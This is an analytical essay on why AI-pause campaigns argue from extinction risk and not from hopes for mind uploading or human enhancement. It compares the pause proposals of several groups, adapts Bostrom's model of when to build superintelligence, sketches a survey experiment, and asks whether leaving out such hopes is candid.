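1. **Safety alone:** governments should pause AI until independent experts agree that people can control more powerful systems.
2. **Uploads as a second reason:** the same message, plus a sentence saying that the pause would also give scientists time to develop mind uploading.
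3. **Uploads as the exit condition:** governments should pause AI until researchers whose minds scientists have copied into computers work out how people can control more powerful systems.
4. **Uploads alone:** governments should pause AI so that scientists can copy human minds into computers before AI exceeds human abilities.

The safety message needs its own exit condition. Otherwise, support for it and the third message could differ because only the third has an exit condition. Every version that mentions uploading should explain it in the same neutral words, because many people won't have heard of it.

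The length of the message and the length of the pause could still confound the results. The second message is longer than the first, so the study should include a fifth group that reads about safety plus an unrelated benefit of a pause, such as time to retrain workers. If both additions lowered support equally, uploading would not be the problem. Researchers could also tell a random half of each group that the pause could last more than twenty years, which would show whether people object to the uploads or to the wait.

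The main outcome should be support for the pause, measured once as a yes or no question and once as a choice between the pause and safety rules. The choice is needed because a ban on more powerful AI loses a lot of support when guardrails are available. Participants should then rate how dangerous they think AI is, which would test for solution aversion, and how much they trust the person making the argument. It would be best to ask for their views on uploading, religion and death a few weeks earlier, so that these questions don't influence their reactions to the message.

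The sample size depends on how small a change the researcher wants to detect. The usual standard is 80% power at 5% significance: an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the levels of support in the two groups. Detecting a fall from 65% to 60% takes about 1,470 people per group, or 5,880 for all four. A fall to 55% takes only about 375 per group, or 1,500 in total. The smaller study could test the predictions for uploads alone and perhaps for the exit condition, but it would probably miss the effect of a second reason. Comparing three messages with the safety message also gives chance three opportunities to produce a false alarm, and a strict correction for this raises 1,470 to about 1,960.

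Asking people their opinion both before and after the message would reduce the number of participants needed. However, *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* reports two survey experiments in which this design produced larger effects, apparently because it let people revise their answers. A larger sample is therefore the safer choice for a study meant to estimate what a campaign message would do in ordinary life.

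Measuring action would be harder. Each group could receive its own petition link, which would let the researcher match signatures to messages, something Battiston and colleagues could not do. But if only 3% sign, a group of 1,470 would produce about 44 signatures, and detecting a fall from 3% to 2% would take roughly 3,800 people per group. A pause organisation with a large mailing list could run that part of the test, though its subscribers would be more sympathetic than the public.

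## Why do pause groups argue from risk and not from transhumanist aims?

Pause groups argue from risk mainly because risk is why they want a pause. None of the best-known campaigns asks for a halt so that scientists can develop mind uploading. MIRI's leaders favour human enhancement, but as a way to use the time once governments have stopped the AI race. Some advocates probably say less about enhancement because they worry about alienating allies, though there is little direct evidence of this.

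### What would end each group's pause

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute organised a letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In October 2025, it organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from MIRI's governance team.

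PauseAI is a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, and ControlAI is a British campaign group. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published its proposal, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence by ten years.

| Proposal | What would stop or slow down | What would end the restriction |
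|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months, and confidence that the risks are manageable |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Superintelligence | Broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
| PauseAI | The most powerful general AI systems | Developers can make them safe and keep them under democratic control |
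| ControlAI, 2024 | Superintelligence | About twenty years, spent on building institutions and then a science of controllable AI |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence | Years of success in alignment research, agreement that its methods work, and controls on misuse |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | The race to superintelligence | A slow, supervised approach that reaches superintelligence in 2040 |

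None of these conditions involves an upload. Uploads would be an awkward way to end the ban under the 2025 statement, because even if uploaded researchers solved alignment, lifting the ban would still require strong public support. About half of Americans opposed uploading in 2023, and many might not trust a safety guarantee from uploaded researchers.

The AI Futures Project's timetable conflicts with the upload rationale. It puts superintelligence in 2040, while Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s. The group wants to use the delay for other purposes. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, describe roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development, with time to solve alignment and share the benefits of AI. Axios' *First look* adds that the group wants to prevent a few companies or countries from gaining too much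 power and to soften mass job losses.

Kokotajlo offers people a hopeful future as well as a warning. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor, arguing that people have to avoid the risks of AI if they want its abundance. A pause campaign can therefore promise the benefits of safe AI without mentioning mind uploading.

### MIRI's "clear and uncomplicated agenda"

MIRI is the most useful case. Yudkowsky and Soares have both endorsed human enhancement, so if any pause group were to campaign on uploads, it would probably be MIRI.

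In May 2024, MIRI published a communications strategy for persuading major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI expects politicians to pass strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, "including their children". It fears that they would otherwise bargain the legislation down until it no longer worked.

MIRI's strategy doesn't mention uploading. Its only hint of a transhumanist aim is in a footnote, where MIRI repeats that it would be tragic never to build smarter-than-human systems but adds that people should build them only once they know how to do so safely.

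You might suspect that MIRI left uploads out because they sound strange. But several people had advised it to be more diplomatic and to avoid spending its credibility on "being weird", and it rejected that advice. It gave three reasons:

- Many organisations already take a pragmatic approach, and many of their staff privately agree with MIRI while saying something weaker in public.
- Audiences are tired of ordinary political messaging and know when someone is manipulating them.
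- A shutdown is such a drastic request that a diluted message wouldn't motivate anyone to carry it out.

MIRI wants a reputation for having "a clear and uncomplicated agenda", and including uploads would complicate it. This is a plausible explanation for their absence, although MIRI doesn't apply this reasoning to uploads itself. MIRI doesn't avoid every uncomfortable subject, since it is willing to tell legislators that their children will die.

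The strategy also proposed a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference for the complications. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book and its online supplement fit that plan, and they defend human enhancement at length in the supplement. Somebody who sees a two-minute television interview probably won't hear that argument, though a curious reader can find it easily.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

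MIRI's leaders have become more open about enhancement, but they now emphasise biology. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a public appeal for scientists, funders and policymakers who want to make people more intelligent. Its reading list covers gene editing, embryo selection and brain–computer interfaces, but not uploading.

The appeal also argues that enhancement could leave less reason to rush towards superhuman AI, even if enhanced people didn't solve alignment. If many more people were very intelligent, science and medicine might advance quickly enough to provide some of the benefits that people hope to get from AI.

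Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why they dropped uploading. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they say biotechnology researchers have told them about promising near-term approaches to enhancing people, but nobody can honestly claim to have such approaches to human emulation. Their argument that enhanced people would share our motives also fits biological enhancement better than uploading, since a slightly cleverer human still has a human brain and body, while an upload could run at high speed and copy itself.

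MIRI still bases its case for a halt on danger. In May 2026, MIRI (2026) described catastrophe as the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. In its latest updates, MIRI warns in one memo that AI agents may soon survive without human help, and in another collects evidence that China is willing to negotiate.

The treaty proposal also shows little sign that anyone was planning around uploads. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. A single human emulation running at normal speed would need at least 600 times that many, according to the 2026 memo on emulation.

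A monitored facility could presumably host an emulation, but the proposal's main text doesn't provide for one. The proposal would also let governments extend its research restrictions to other approaches that seemed likely to produce superintelligence. These could include emulation, especially if researchers planned to modify the uploads. Authors who wanted a pause mainly for the sake of uploading would surely have tried to protect emulation research.

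Yudkowsky's own views are hard to reconcile with the treaty's exit condition. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes his guess that unenhanced alignment researchers, given a hundred years, would choose a "plausible-sounding non-solution" that kills everyone. If he is right, governments could lift the restrictions after experts agreed that they had solved alignment, and humanity would still go extinct.

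For Yudkowsky, then, enhancement is close to a requirement for ending a pause safely. tsvibt (2025) reads him similarly in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, an essay in favour of human intelligence amplification. But this doesn't make enhancement his reason for wanting a pause, because a person can want a pause before deciding what should follow it.

### Believing the argument

The simplest explanation is that pause groups believe the argument from risk. Someone who accepts the forecast of extinction in MIRI's *The Problem* already has sufficient reason to stop AI development, and the prospect of mind uploading adds very little to that reason.

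Most people in the wider coalition probably have no transhumanist aims. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also help with problems such as mass unemployment and the misuse of AI. A campaign that already has several reasons for a pause doesn't need one that most of its supporters would find unfamiliar.

Belief in the danger doesn't explain what the pause is for, though. A reader of a newsletter from MIRI (2024) objected that a pause is useful only if people use the extra time for something in particular, and asked why MIRI wouldn't sponsor more of the necessary research. The complaint is reasonable, and MIRI can answer it by mentioning alignment research or better institutions, which are much easier to explain than uploads.

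### Too far away to plan around

Uploading also looks too distant to many people who want a pause. In the discussion of MIRI's January 2024 strategy, one commenter argued that campaigners should concentrate on pausing, regulating and stigmatising AI, because uploading was many decades away and extremely dangerous AI perhaps only a few years away. Around that time, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave uploading a 1% chance of arriving before AGI.

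Given that forecast, nobody can treat uploads as a substitute for a pause. Uploading could still be useful during a pause, since the purpose of a pause would be to change the order in which the technologies arrive.

The fact that uploading is far off can even be a reason to start work on it now. If a pause is likely to be short or fragile, an established group of researchers could use it immediately, whereas a new field would spend the first few years recruiting people and buying microscopes. I find this fairly persuasive as a case for funding research, but it doesn't give campaigners much reason to change what they tell the public.

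### Some pause advocates fear uploads too

Others leave out uploads because they think uploads would be dangerous. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that if uploads multiplied, as Hanson expected, they might take over the economy, and ordinary humans could die out unless the uploads chose to support them.

An upload could cause a disaster without bad intentions. A kind person with superhuman abilities might run a careless physics experiment, or decide after a million subjective years that everyone would be happier as part of a single mind. One possible safeguard is to upload people with varied values and enhance them slowly, so that nobody gets far ahead of the others. But anyone who thinks even this would probably fail has little reason to want uploading to be the condition for ending a pause.

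Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that biological enhancement has a milder version of the problem, since people could reasonably fear a power grab by the enhanced researchers. They would choose visibly altruistic people, increase their intelligence slowly and place them in a well-designed institution. These precautions sound sensible, but institutions of ordinary people already struggle to restrain their cleverest members.

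tsvibt offers a short argument that enhancement would still reduce the danger. Making people less intelligent wouldn't make humanity safer, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the safest one, so making people more intelligent probably would help. The weak step is the claim about less intelligent people. A slightly less capable species might have taken another century to invent advanced computer chips, which would have given it more time to develop stable institutions.

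A reader asked why the *AI 2040* group's long-pause scenario omitted human enhancement. One author replied that enhanced children might grow up and build superintelligence faster, and that many of the people now racing to build it are already very intelligent. The author also thought better public reasoning and reliable ways to monitor AI projects could matter more than enhancement.

### The transhumanist case for hurrying

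Transhumanist hopes can also make a pause look like a mistake. The University of Western Australia's *Could you move from your biological body to a computer?* names the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a key advocate of uploading. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for reaching AGI quickly and then, in many cases, pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

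(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence extended average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would fall to 33%. The argument for hurrying is therefore strongest for people who expect radical life extension, who are also the most likely to be interested in uploading.

Bostrom's assumptions let us estimate how many years of life people could lose by waiting for uploads. Suppose a twenty-year pause removed all the risk from superintelligence. With one person in 40 dying each year, about 39% of people alive today would die before the pause ended. The average person could expect about 16 years of life during the pause, plus a 61% chance of another 1,400 years, or roughly 865 years in total. Launching immediately would give them an expected 1,400 × (1 − *x*) years, where *x* is the risk from launching now, so waiting would increase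 their life expectancy only if *x* were above 38%.

This calculation extends Bostrom's simple model and isn't a result from the paper, but it shows how strongly the case for a long pause depends on the size of the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares would choose to wait, because they put the risk far above 38%. Someone who put it at 10% and cared only about the expected lifespan of people alive today would not wait.

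The result changes if future generations matter. Extinction would prevent them from existing, while a delay of a few decades would harm them comparatively little. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out and notes that, in principle, very long delays could be best if they count. People may also value the next ten years more than ten years in the distant future. Bostrom does model this preference, and it usually makes a longer wait more attractive.

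In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research will progress fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system. Under this assumption, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. A pause for mind uploading would need to start much earlier and last much longer.

The people who most need life extension would lose the most from a pause. Bostrom argues that, other things equal, the old and the ill should prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence, since they may not survive a long wait. He also treats uploading as a possible result of superintelligence, whereas the argument for pausing AI to develop uploading requires scientists to achieve it before superintelligence arrives.

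One of Bostrom's results is more favourable to a long pause. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without AGI, they could wait 50 years for safer AI at a lower risk of death than they now face over ten years. A transhumanist who expected such a breakthrough could support a long pause, but uploading is too far away to provide that reassurance.

Bostrom also fears that governments could extend a temporary pause until it became a permanent ban. Some people who now support a ban on superintelligence would welcome that, but a transhumanist would lose most of what they hope for, including any technology that only superintelligence could provide.

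### Allies who oppose transhumanism

People who disagree on many other issues signed the 2025 statement. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon, the conservative host Glenn Beck, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

Bannon's programme, *War Room*, has had a "transhumanism editor", Joe Allen, who wrote a book describing transhumanism as a war against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares appeared on the programme in September 2025 to promote their book. Many of its viewers probably see superintelligence and mind uploading as parts of the same project. Telling them to pause AI so that scientists can upload people would be asking them to stop one part of that project for the sake of another.

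Conservative objections to transhumanism are much older than this coalition. In 2004, the political theorist Francis Fukuyama named transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea in *Foreign Policy* magazine. He feared that people who enhanced themselves would claim greater rights than everyone else. That objection applies directly to a plan in which a few enhanced researchers decide when the world may build superintelligence.

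Religious supporters may have deeper objections. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. A Catholic who supports a pause for that reason may well doubt that a computer copy is a person.

None of this proves that campaigners keep quiet about uploading to please their allies. No prominent signatory seems to have threatened to leave over it, and most groups said little about it before the coalition formed. MIRI also published its appeal for enhancement researchers where any journalist or religious ally could find it.

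The clearest evidence that audiences matter comes from the *AI 2040* author who explained why the long-pause scenario omitted enhancement. The author doubted its importance and admitted being reluctant to discuss a subject that upsets so many people unless it seemed important enough. This mixture of motives is believable, because the reaction gives advocates an easy reason to leave out uploads if they consider them marginal, but those who consider them essential will mention them anyway.

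Even without enhancement, the scenario struck some people as strange. One reader in a forum thread on *AI 2040* doubted that it would persuade policymakers, saying they neither know nor care about "acausal trade" (cooperation between agents who can't communicate with or influence each other). Including mind uploading would have given policymakers another reason to dismiss the scenario.

MIRI has a particular reason to avoid such distractions because it seeks support across the political spectrum. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists recent appearances on the left-wing British outlet Novara Media and on Fox News. Both audiences face the same danger of extinction, but they could disagree sharply about genetic engineering or uploading.

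Yudkowsky and Soares's offer to postpone the argument over enhancement is easy to accept while there is no pause. If governments did stop AI development, the coalition would have to decide how to use the time, and some of its members would try to stop former allies who wanted enhanced researchers to make AI safe.

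## Is it candid to campaign on risk while hoping for uploads?

An advocate who hopes for uploads can leave that hope out of the campaign and still be candid, provided they would end the pause on the terms the campaign has given, such as researchers proving AI safe. If they say the pause will last until AI is safe but would keep it until uploads exist, they are asking people to support a different policy from the one they heard about.

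Critics have made the charge of concealment mainly against Yudkowsky and Soares. The charge is partly wrong, because their 2025 book openly recommends human enhancement. But the passage on enhancement is short, and it leaves out uploading and most of what Yudkowsky has said elsewhere about the distant future.

### The charge

The best-known critics are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to one of the movements they now criticise. They coined the term "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and the rationalist community that Yudkowsky founded. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public discussion between the two, Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises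 Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper, which traces the drive to build AGI to the eugenics movement and argues that AGI's supporters use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

The accusation of lacking candour fits AI companies better than pause groups. A company can talk about safety while it rushes to build more powerful AI, but MIRI wants to halt frontier development and put international inspectors in data centres, which would make AI developers far more accountable than they are now.

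Torres accuses pause advocates directly in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The charge rests on three premises:

1. Some leading advocates of a pause want enhanced or uploaded people to succeed humans as they are now.
2. Most audiences would dislike that aim.
3. The campaigns leave it out, so people support a halt without knowing what its leaders hope will follow.

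There is good evidence that Yudkowsky wants such a future. Torres quotes him describing a happy future as "beings of light having lots of fun" in a computing fabric powered by the sun. He also said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create godlike minds that cared about each other, though he insisted that nobody faces that choice.

The evidence is weaker for Torres's conclusion that Yudkowsky and Soares don't care whether our species survives, as long as it leaves successors. In the same set of quotations, Yudkowsky sees a case for letting living people choose eternal youth without any brain upgrades. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Soares call wiping out humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right". They would probably accept a future in which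 everyone had freely chosen to become something else, but that is very different from accepting one in which AI kills everyone.

Torres is right that "human extinction" is ambiguous. If the last biological human chose to upload, Torres would say that humanity had died out, while Yudkowsky and Soares might say it had continued in another form. Many voters would side with Torres. But the disagreement doesn't affect the case for a pause, since a superintelligence that killed everyone would cause human extinction on either definition.

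The premise about audiences is fairly safe for uploading, which about half of Americans opposed in 2023. It is less certain for gene editing and embryo selection, the methods the book's website now emphasises, because the surveys on uploading didn't cover them.

On the right, Joe Allen, who is or was *War Room*'s "transhumanism editor", objects to transhumanism itself. This differs from a complaint about concealment, because he would object just as much to an advocate who was completely open about wanting to upload people.

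### What the book says about enhancement

The charge depends on the doubtful premise that campaigners leave out their aim. In chapter 13 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call a halt only a first step and ask what should come second. They write, "If you asked us, we'd recommend augmenting humans to make them smarter," and direct readers to the online supplement for details.

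They also say, though only in a footnote, that they would not want a permanent halt even if one were possible, because they believe life from Earth should eventually "fill the stars with fun and wonder". That phrase comes from the book, although Torres quotes it as evidence of a utopian vision that the book avoids.

Torres's Truthdig article doesn't mention the recommendation to augment humans, but its criticism is fairer on two other points. Chapter 13 doesn't mention uploading, and few readers will learn much about the authors' hopes from a footnote. The book also says that humanity "could still decide not to build" superintelligence, which someone who wants a permanent ban could easily take as agreement.

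Yudkowsky and Soares are blunter in their online supplement, where they say that humanity should build superintelligence someday and that a future locked into the values of the 21st century sounds "outright dystopian". They explain that they left this subject out of the main book because it didn't seem important to the core argument. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they say that humanity should be augmenting people, but that trying to match unrestrained AI this way would be like building a cyborg horse in 1908 to compete with the Model T.

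Uploading is harder to find. The website's appeal for enhancement researchers doesn't mention it, but the first item on the reading list appears to be *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, which has a section on scanning human brains, simulating one, and then improving the software so that the simulated brain thinks better. A determined journalist could find this in a few minutes, but an ordinary reader who read only the book wouldn't see it.

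The wording matters too, because "make them smarter" sounds like better schooling. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) describes plans of this kind as creating "a successor species", typically through repeated embryo selection that might produce IQs of 300 or more. Yudkowsky and Soares have something milder in mind, though they use the phrase "genetically engineered supergeniuses" in the supplement. But if enhanced people might be harder to align than AI, as the title of the 2025 essay suggests, enhancement is a possible danger as well as a hope, and supporters of a pause have a stronger claim to hear about a danger than about a hope.

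### How reviewers responded

Several reviewers paid little attention to enhancement. The blogger Scott Alexander gives it one sentence in *Book Review*, writing that the authors "weakly suggest" using the decades of a ban to enhance people and have them work on AI safety. He doesn't object to the idea. He would have preferred fewer pages on controlling chips and more on persuading countries to agree to a ban.

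Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* doesn't mention enhancement. She complains instead that the book barely defends the idea that AI will leap suddenly from subhuman to superhuman ability. She worries about superintelligence herself, so she probably left enhancement out because other weaknesses bothered her more. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* calls the book's argument urgent but poorly developed. Publishers Weekly's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the book's proposals as treaties against dangerous research and limits on how many chips anyone can link together.

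Torres also calls the title dishonest, because the authors mean that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence in the near future. A LessWrong review, also called *Book Review*, draws the narrower conclusion that building it would be unwise "under anything like current conditions". So at least one reader understood the qualification, though LessWrong's readers know Yudkowsky's views much better than most people who see the cover in a shop.

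These reactions come from a handful of people who review books or write about AI, so they can't show how the public would respond to the recommendation. They do suggest that a reader can finish the book without thinking enhancement is an important part of it, which is roughly what its authors intended.

### Does the risk argument need the aim?

People can find superintelligence frightening without wanting uploads. Torres and Allen, two of transhumanism's fiercest critics, accept much of the argument from risk. Torres agrees that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and wants a permanent ban. Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025) quotes a passage from Allen's book warning that advanced AI will "blow humans away" at persuasion, deception and military strategy, and could copy itself and mutate like bacteria. Allen also discussed the conservative case for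 regulating AI on the podcast Nonzero (2025).

Torres and Gebru's own account of the movement also supports this. In their Truthdig discussion, Torres says that "doomers" such as Yudkowsky and the accelerationists who want to speed up AI share much the same vision of a digital, immortal future, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. If that is right, Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger explains why he wants a halt better than his transhumanism does, since people with the same hopes want the opposite.

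Brennan similarly argues in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that many followers of effective altruism worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism, and thinks Torres too often treats anyone who holds one of the seven ideologies as holding them all. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, is a prominent advocate with a different aim. In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he calls on humanity to "close the Gates" to AGI and superintelligence.

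A campaigner's aim still affects how long they want the halt to last. Torres thinks it should never end because nobody could ever control a self-improving system. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, so the two sides could support the same treaty but vote differently on whether to lift it.

Hoping for uploads also affects how far people should trust an advocate's judgement. Someone who checks the argument can ignore its author's hopes, but most voters can't check claims about alignment. They have to rely on people who seem to know, so they have a legitimate interest in what those people want. This interest is stronger because most pause supporters don't share the hope for uploads, so they can't assume that the movement's leaders want what they want.

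### When leaving it out becomes misleading

Brennan also replies to Torres that every social movement avoids needless controversy and tries not to put people off. That is a good defence of ordinary tact. A group that campaigns for larger hen cages doesn't deceive anyone by not mentioning that its director is vegan, but it would deceive farmers if it promised never to ask for anything more.

The same distinction applies to two advocates who privately hope for uploads and tell the public that a pause will last "until AI is safe." Suppose researchers prove in 2040 that they can control superintelligence, but nobody has yet uploaded a human. The advocate who meant what the campaign said would support lifting the pause. The one who was waiting for uploads would look for reasons to keep it, and people who had supported the pause on the stated terms would learn that those terms were false.

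The two would also disagree if the first upload arrived while AI was still dangerous. The advocate who was only waiting for uploads would then let AI companies resume, and frightened supporters would lose the protection they were promised.

Yudkowsky's position falls between these two. He wants AI to be safe before the pause ends, so the stated condition is sincere, but he doubts that unenhanced people could ever meet it. Voters who expected a short delay would get one closer to decades, followed by a decision in which genetically enhanced researchers play a large part. Leaving that out would let voters misjudge how much they were agreeing to, even though it wouldn't be a lie. He and Soares largely avoid this by giving the timescale in the supplement.

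They openly give a tactical reason for keeping enhancement out of the demand itself. In chapter 13, they argue that the coalition should be as broad as possible and that adding any other request "risks human extinction, if the bigger package fails". They apply the same rule to other subjects, declining to say, for example, whether they support AI in military drones. This is some evidence for the critics' suspicion that campaigners think about what allies will tolerate. But they are not hiding it, since they explain in a bestselling book what they are leaving out of the demand and why.

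Specialists discuss the subject even more freely. In the LessWrong thread *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, one participant preferred to use the extra time for brain emulation, while another preferred gene editing. The supporter of gene editing claimed that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had stopped supporting this kind of research because it had become too concerned about its image. If this one person's impression is accurate, some of the silence comes from funders rather than campaigners.

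An organization that publishes an aim on a specialist forum isn't keeping it secret, but people who sign a petition may still not know about it. MIRI's leaders do sometimes reach a wider audience. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said that a superintelligence that people could steer might bring abundance and flourishing on an otherwise impossible scale. A listener who wanted superintelligence banned forever would learn that MIRI wants something different.

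### Disclosing early or waiting for exposure

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves warn against hiding the reasons for a policy. In chapter 13, they criticise AI safety groups that propose modest rules, such as bans on deepfakes, while slipping in clauses meant for much more dangerous AI. They say they have watched reasonable lawmakers "smell something rotten" and reject the whole proposal. Their example is California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill whose early drafts could have let the attorney general sue a company over suspected danger. Legislators narrowed those clauses because the bill's stated concerns didn't justify them, and the governor vetoed the bill anyway.

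This is an anecdote from people who already favoured bluntness, and bills fail for many reasons. Still, it shows a practical problem for anyone with a hidden interest in uploads. Campaigners can leave that interest off a leaflet, but it would be much harder to keep out of a treaty, because somebody would eventually ask who had requested an exemption for emulations.

Experiments with mock juries give some support to disclosing first. They have generally found that a damaging fact does less harm when a lawyer reveals it before the other side can, a tactic psychologists call "stealing thunder." But jurors in these experiments hear the fact either way, while a campaign that stays silent may never be exposed and so may avoid whatever harm disclosure would do.

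The decision depends on three quantities. If *d* is the support a campaign loses by disclosing now, *e* is what it would lose if an opponent exposed the aim later, and *p* is the chance of exposure, then disclosing costs less when

*d* < *p* × *e*

Nobody has measured how much support a pause campaign would lose by disclosing its hopes for uploads (*d*) or by having them exposed (*e*). If disclosure lowered support by two points and exposure lowered it by ten, campaigners should disclose whenever they thought the chance of exposure was above 20%. The closest evidence on *e* comes from experiments on corporate front groups, where the loss is probably larger than it would be for a pause group.

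For Yudkowsky and Soares, exposure has already happened because Torres has published the quotations. Any opponent of a pause bill can put "clear all the humans off the Earth" in an advertisement. The words come from a rambling speculation about leaving the planet as a park, and may refer to people moving into computers by choice, but an opponent would leave that out of a thirty-second advertisement. MIRI would be better off if voters had already heard a calmer version from MIRI itself. A local PauseAI volunteer who has never thought about uploading has no such hopes to disclose.

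A campaign could disclose the hope for uploads on its website and leave it out of the main message, where it would probably reduce support. Two sentences would be enough: "Some of us hope that people will one day use technology to enhance or upload their minds. We would support ending the pause once independent experts agree that AI is safe, whether or not anyone has been enhanced or uploaded by then." The second sentence matters more because it makes clear that the hope doesn't change the conditions for ending the pause.

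Yudkowsky couldn't honestly sign it as it stands. Because he doubts unenhanced researchers, he would have to add that he wouldn't trust the experts' agreement until much smarter people had checked it. That condition would be harder to defend on television, but voters would know what he was asking for.
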